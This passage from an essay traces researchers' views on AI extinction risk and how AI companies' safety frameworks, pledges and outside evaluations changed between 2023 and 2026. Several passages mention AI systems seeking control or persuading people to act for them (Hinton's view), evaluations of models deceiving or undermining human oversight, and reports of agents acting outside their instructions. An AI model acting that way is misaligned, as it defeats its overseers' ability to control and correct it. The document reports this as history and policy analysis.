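Horvitz had not necessarily changed his mind, since a person can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it. Even so, in 2023 he was helping to alarm the public, whereas the panel he co-chaired in 2009 had wanted to reassure it.

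Signing the statement required almost no sacrifice. The chief executives who signed kept training larger models, and critics suspected them of advertising how powerful their products were. The executives could repeat Altman's argument from 2015 that somebody careful should build the technology, and their signatures are consistent with either explanation.

### Hinton's reasons

Hinton left Google in early May 2023, aged 75. He had long believed that computer models were inferior to the brain, but he now thought that digital intelligence might be better. Brown reports his reasons in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain but knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any person. Copies of a model running on different computers can also share what they learn. If one copy learns some quantum mechanics,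 all of them know it, whereas a physicist has to teach it slowly to each student.

Hinton was also impressed that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

Hinton expected people to let AI systems set their own subgoals, and thought the systems would then seek control, much as Bostrom had argued. He thought they would not need robot bodies, because they could persuade people to act for them. He didn't sign the pause letter. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, given the competition between companies and between the United States and China.

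Interviewed in Stockholm in December 2024, when he was there to receive the Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton said he regretted not worrying sooner (Nobel Prize organisation, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). He had always thought that superintelligence was "a long way off", but now gave even odds that AI would surpass people within about four to 19 years. The only good example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and that had taken a lot of evolution to produce. But he thought it was as crazy to be certain that AI would take over as to be certain that all would be well.

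Hinton's resignation is better evidence of conviction than a signature. He said he left Google to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly" (Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023)). He also gave his age as a reason, though, and a famous 75-year-old gives up less by resigning than a young engineer does. According to CJME, he has since done little of what he calls "frontier research" and has spent his time urging others to work on safety, as he had planned. He was still warning of the dangers in November 2026, when he said that AI might cause a large accident within a year, such as a temporary failure of electricity grids or financial systems (Williams, 2026, *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*).

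### Bengio's reasons

Bengio explained his change of mind in unusual detail in the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had known the arguments for years and had followed the reasoning in a draft of Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI, but he still felt good about his work. Like many of his colleagues, he thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would benefit greatly before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for a machine that would probably work quite differently from existing ones. Ng had said much the same in 2015.

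When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by what it could do. GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning, and OpenAI had probably achieved this mainly with more computing power and more or better data, without a fundamentally new design. Bengio had been working on a way to improve reasoning in neural networks, so he could imagine how someone might close the remaining gap. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to five to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

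He also realised that people could cheaply adapt a harmless model for malicious purposes, or turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to control such an agent.

Bengio thought emotion had delayed his change of opinion. Researchers want to believe their work is good for the world, and he had found it painful to consider that his might not be. He recognised that psychological biases could be affecting his new opinion too. He argued for caution because he thought decision-makers should treat uncertainty differently from scientists. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

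Bengio's conduct changed more than Hinton's, partly because he was still running a large research institute. He signed the pause letter, testified to the US Senate and led an international scientific report on AI risks, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. By June 2025 he had stopped working on the problem that made him famous to work on the danger he saw in it, and that month he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

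Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds because of what AI systems could do. Neither credited the celebrities of 2014 and 2015. This supports Selman's earlier guess that the field's own results would influence researchers most.

### LeCun and Ng's objections

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In a 2024 interview, he argued that people assume anything fluent must be intelligent (summarised in TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*). He thought language models lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, all of which he said a house cat had to some degree. If he was right, a dangerous machine would need a design that nobody had yet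 invented.

By October 2026 LeCun had qualified this. He told reporters at an event in Seoul that AI mostly reproduced existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ["Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction"]). These are large exceptions, because mathematics requires reasoning and AI is itself software. He still had "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He argued that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many separate areas. He also argued that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

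Engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes and changing the design. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, doubted that this would always work for AI, because there might be a case where "you only have one shot at getting something right". LeCun and his critics disagree more about whether people could still correct the first serious failure than about the value of engineering. Bengio hoped that LeCun was right but did not want to leave public safety to competition and the profit motive, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

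By 2023 Ng no longer compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but he still could not see how AI would cause extinction. He called the proposed pause a terrible idea, arguing that only governments could enforce it and that they would be stopping a technology they did not understand. In June he discussed the risk with Hinton, and they agreed that researchers should try to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had. That December he described giving GPT-4 access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, telling it to reduce carbon emissions and pointing out that humans were the main cause. GPT-4 never used the command and proposed measures such as a publicity campaign instead.

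This is some evidence against the simplest version of Bostrom's paperclip story, but weak evidence about more capable systems, or about systems that understand what people want and have acquired other goals in training. Ng also complained that the routes to extinction were too vague to assess. Bengio (2023) argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability deserves attention when the possible harm is so large. But this reasoning needs some estimate of the probability, and nobody has a reliable one.

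In October 2023 Ng also accused large technology companies of encouraging fear of extinction to obtain rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, which did not fit Ng's theory. Ng's suspicion is more plausible about chief executives than about retired professors. LeCun had commercial interests too, since Meta was giving away its models and he later founded a company to build an alternative to language models. But he had been making similar arguments since 2015.

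Other prominent researchers still agree with LeCun and Ng. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer from Berkeley, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He said the fear was common among young employees of AI companies, many of whom he did not consider real engineers, but not among researchers. Hinton and Bengio, however, are both longtime researchers who have warned of extinction.

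### The objection from present harms

The pause letter cited the paper on language models that led to Gebru's departure from Google, and Gebru, Bender and colleagues objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the letter did not address companies that took artists' work without permission or underpaid the workers who filtered disturbing text. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" made it easier to blame a machine for what its builders had done.

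They wanted laws that forced companies to disclose their training data and made them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected by AI, such as gig workers and migrants, to have a say in decisions about it. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

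The organisers of the two statements paid some attention to present harms. The pause letter mentions propaganda and automation, and asks governments to make companies liable for harm. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that governments and industry should confront both immediate risks and the threat to human existence (Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed also shared many of Gebru's concerns.

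Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich later tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people. In experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons, people who read such warnings became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This answers the objection for public opinion. But Gebru and her colleagues were also complaining about where politicians, journalists and other researchers direct their attention, and the experiments did not measure how those groups spend their limited time.

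### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also criticised the pause letter. Two years later, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they set out a fuller alternative to the idea of AI as a potential superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

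Their prediction depends on separating what a model can do from what people use it for. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of large language models. Researchers invent the models, companies turn them into products such as code editors, individuals begin making simple apps, and eventually people change how they work. Each step takes time. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and this would give people time to find and correct problems.

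They therefore prefer building resilience, for example through better computer security, to taking drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence. Such measures might concentrate AI in a few organisations and make society more fragile if the technology turns out to be normal.

In a reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A gradual start does not settle whether it will. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories would also do little to delay recursive self-improvement, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger about the economy than about AI companies.

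### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI seemed to act on the warning by creating a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was potentially a real sacrifice, because computing power is the scarcest resource in an AI company. But OpenAI's total was growing quickly, so the pledged amount would become a much smaller share of it in later years.

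The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the share it had promised. Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it.

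OpenAI did not publish figures showing how much computing power the team received. It continued safety research elsewhere in the company after the team ended. But its promise to the team was the most specific commitment any of the companies had made in 2023, and OpenAI seems to have broken it once it wanted the computing power for products. Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar research and Sutskever founded his own company, which suggests that both still believed in the work.

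### The right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take the shares away and released former employees from the agreements.

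In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop banning employees from criticizing them over risks, to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

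Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Signing could damage a career, so the small number of signatures is difficult to compare with the thousands on the pause letter. Kokotajlo's refusal is evidence about only one person, but it is some of the strongest evidence from this period that a researcher meant what he said, because he expected at the time to lose a fortune.

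### The split over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to guard against some of the dangers researchers had warned about. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a disaster such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

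Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. LeCun and Ng opposed it, along with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had created a very influential collection of labelled images. Li feared that developers would stop sharing their models if they could be liable for what other people did with them, and that this would hurt universities and small companies. Ng argued that the law should regulate uses of the technology, not the technology. He said that an electric motor can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Supporters replied that the bill covered only the most expensive models, whose developers were better placed than anyone to test them for dangerous abilities.

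AI companies also disagreed about the bill. Although Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency the year before, OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill, some against their employer's position.

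Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it would regulate models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky situations. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and protects employees who report serious risks. In California, the employees who had asked for a right to warn got part of what they wanted.

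### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The ban would have no fixed end date, unlike the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter. By August 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter had received.

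Hinton, who had thought in 2023 that stopping was unrealistic, signed this time. So did Bengio, Russell and Wozniak, along with people who had little else in common, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Critics asked who would judge whether scientists agreed, and how a government could recognise a superintelligence before anyone had built one. The statement was easier to sign because it left these questions open, but that also made it harder to turn into law.

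Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the call for a ban on superintelligence. They could endorse the 2023 extinction statement while continuing to build more capable systems, because it set out a priority but not how to pursue it. A ban would have required them to give up something their companies were openly trying to create.

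## 2023 to 2026: Risk assessment inside AI companies

Well before the call for a ban on superintelligence, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. No company had published one before September 2023. By the end of 2026 the leading American companies routinely tested for such abilities, and two of them had agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Over the same period, the leading companies weakened the promises that might have forced them to stop development.

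### How a frontier safety framework works

The frameworks differ in detail, but the steps are much the same:

1. The company names an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping people make biological weapons.
2. It sets a threshold, which describes how good a model would have to be at this before the company considered it dangerous.
3. Its researchers test new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
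4. If a model has reached the threshold, or might have, the company adds safeguards.
5. Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as sets of expert questions and trials that compare how well people plan a task with and without the model. They also need to draw out the model's best performance, because a careless test can miss an ability. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for doing so, and that it had finished one round of testing three days late. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

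There are two main kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from the model. Security safeguards stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company needs both, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the deployment safeguards.

Researchers run the tests but don't make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether to go ahead. The board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. A framework is therefore evidence of managers' attitudes as well as researchers'.

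### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under level 2 of its "AI Safety Levels", which are numbered sets of safeguards. At this level, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Under Anthropic's policy, a model needed level 3 if it reached certain capability thresholds, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below them.

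Claude Opus 4 fell into the second category. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model could give dangerous help with weapons. Its researchers had ruled this out for the previous model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic applied level 3 as a precaution. At the same time, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under level 2, according to its account of the tests.

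The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. The weights are a very large file, so stealing them would take a long time, giving Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

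Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had begun preparing these measures before it knew which model would need them. But on 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic also made the level 3 standard easier to meet by no longer requiring the security measures to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from the many people who would use the model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. That may be right, but the timing of the change invites suspicion.

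In March, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before developing models that needed the level below. When news of the Opus 4 decision leaked, a critic published a forum post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

Later tests did not settle whether the safeguards were necessary, and Anthropic kept them. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that more capable models are available by the time they finish.

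Anthropic (2025) also tried out a broader kind of risk assessment on Opus 4. The company examined whether the model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals, and asked METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to review the result.

The precaution used extra computing power and staff time, and the classifiers sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic later described these drawbacks as reasonable. It accepted them to follow its own rule when the evidence was unclear, but it did not have to give up the release of Opus 4. OpenAI made a similar choice that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as potentially dangerous in biology without definite evidence that it was.

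### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first risk assessment framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks by March 2026.

Governments encouraged AI companies to assess risks. In November 2023, at the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

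Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) among them. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France the following February, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

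More companies had joined the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

The commitments included no penalty for breaking them, and some signatories broke them. In July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Z.ai still had no published framework and Mistral had not published a full one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that more organisations across the wider industry have policies on responsible AI, but that progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

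### How independent experts grade the companies

The July 2026 finding about Z.ai and Mistral comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies roughly every six months. The institute gathered evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas, until 3 June. Seven experts, including Russell, each graded the companies from A to F in each area and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

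| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F |
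| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F | F |

The last three columns are from July 2026. Anthropic's best grade was a B+, for sharing information. All the companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling much more capable systems. Even the leading companies explained their tests better than they explained what they would do about a model they could not control.

The panel is not neutral, because the Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and panellists Russell and David Krueger have long warned about extinction. The grades also depend on each expert's view of what a company ought to do, and readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A small change between editions therefore means little. The large gaps between companies are more convincing, since anyone can check whether a company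 has published a framework.

The panel's recommendations show weaknesses in the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure connecting test results to release decisions, so a model could cross a threshold without any effect on its release.

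### Late and missing safety reports

Companies usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, but did not publish a report until mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a report until August.

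In 2025, researchers at rival companies objected to the Grok release because xAI had not explained how it tested the model. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation "reckless". Competitors have reasons to criticise each other, but this complaint was new. In 2019, researchers had mocked OpenAI for holding back GPT-2.

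### Anthropic's policy before and after 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised the new version four times by July.

| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or release without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic carries out its own plans whatever competitors do, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
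| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause | A promise to delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
| Stopping hostile states from stealing a model | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
| First threshold for automating AI research | A model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed |
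| Regular reporting on overall risk | None | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already used. The changes affected what it would do about later, more dangerous models.

It gave several reasons. If one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Some of the security the old policy called for might also be impossible without a government's help. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

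The first reason is a serious argument, but every company can make it, and each profits from the conclusion. Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund also pointed out that a pause would have credibly signalled that the danger was real and might have moved governments to act. They thought a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.

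Even so, they came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. If their doubts were correct, the rewrite changed Anthropic's statements more than its likely conduct. But many people had believed the promise, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not correct them.

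Anthropic also changed its threshold for automating research when models were getting close to it. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said it was becoming difficult to be confident about this. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, the new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

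The replacement is much harder to reach. In Anthropic's example, a company in a normal year trains its models with three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. In July Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up its research but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

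### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic had always reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. In 2023 it said it might do so in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened this to cover any competitor that was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it loosened its restrictions for that reason, it said, it would press the US government to regulate the risk.

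Since 2026 Anthropic has instead listed the two cases in which it would delay its most capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay them for as long as it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models are being careful, it will delay them until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

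OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind describes its strongest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if other companies adopted them too.

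The Future of Life Institute's panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that they were doing so before governments had established a lasting alternative. Russell said the companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His criticism is harsher than the companies' written commitments alone justify, because Anthropic still promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do. But in Seoul in 2024, the signatories had promised to stop if they could not control the risks, and did not make this promise conditional on their competitors' actions.

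### Restricted releases

However, companies have kept some models from the general public because of their risks. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a person from a 15-second recording, but offered it only to a small group of partners because people could use it for impersonation. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a much more important model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

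Anthropic's framework did not require this. The company had never made cyberattacks a formal category of risk, and the February rewrite had removed the references to them. Two months after weakening the policy, Anthropic made its most visible sacrifice because of a danger the policy did not cover. A reader who judged the company only by its written promises would have missed that sacrifice.

Anthropic's sacrifice is difficult to measure. It gave up revenue from ordinary customers and risked letting a competitor release something similar first. But a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, as critics had said of GPT-2, and a company short of computing power may not want millions of people to use its most expensive model.

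### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers or help with cyberattacks. The outside groups depended on what the company chose to show them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders also often tested too late, when the model was finished and close to release. By then a company's employees may have been using it for months. Apollo Research adds that much of the risk depends on how a company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn by testing a model remotely.

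In February and March 2026, METR examined the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were themselves using. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Repeated reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions in the summer and autumn of 2026 strengthened calls for independent inspection. In September, as part of a wider call for a slower pace, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun working there. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access")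 that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customers' data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

In its first report under this arrangement, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence might help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but a company trying to protect its trade secrets would give the same one.

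METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

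METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned how close the estimate was only because Anthropic had let an outsider read the private report. Anthropic's policy requires such a review if a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating research, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. METR's earlier work may also have affected what Anthropic published. METR (2026) updated its review of the company's first Risk Report to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the text.

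OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research and Transluce have narrower access at OpenAI than METR's at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, within agreed limits on what they may see. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it insisted on the right to explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

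Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the company had not kept that promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access later.

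Neither company has given outsiders the power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Still, in 2023 no frontier AI company let outside critics work in its offices, and these evaluators can embarrass a company in a way that its own safety staff rarely can.

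### What the law now requires

Since the start of 2026, the law has required some of this work. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

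The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. A code of practice explains how they can comply, though companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to write a framework, report on each model and, with some exceptions, have independent experts test it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

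These laws make a published framework much weaker evidence of a company's attitude to risk than it was in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks when no law required them to. A company that publishes one in 2026 may only be complying with the law. The Future of Life Institute observed that several companies had expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, although the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. It also found that public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

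But the companies' voluntary work also shaped the law. Williams and Freund describe the early frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. Researchers who wrote a policy for one company in 2023 therefore helped create legal duties for competitors that might never have written a policy themselves. Anthropic had hoped for this and supported SB 53 before it passed.

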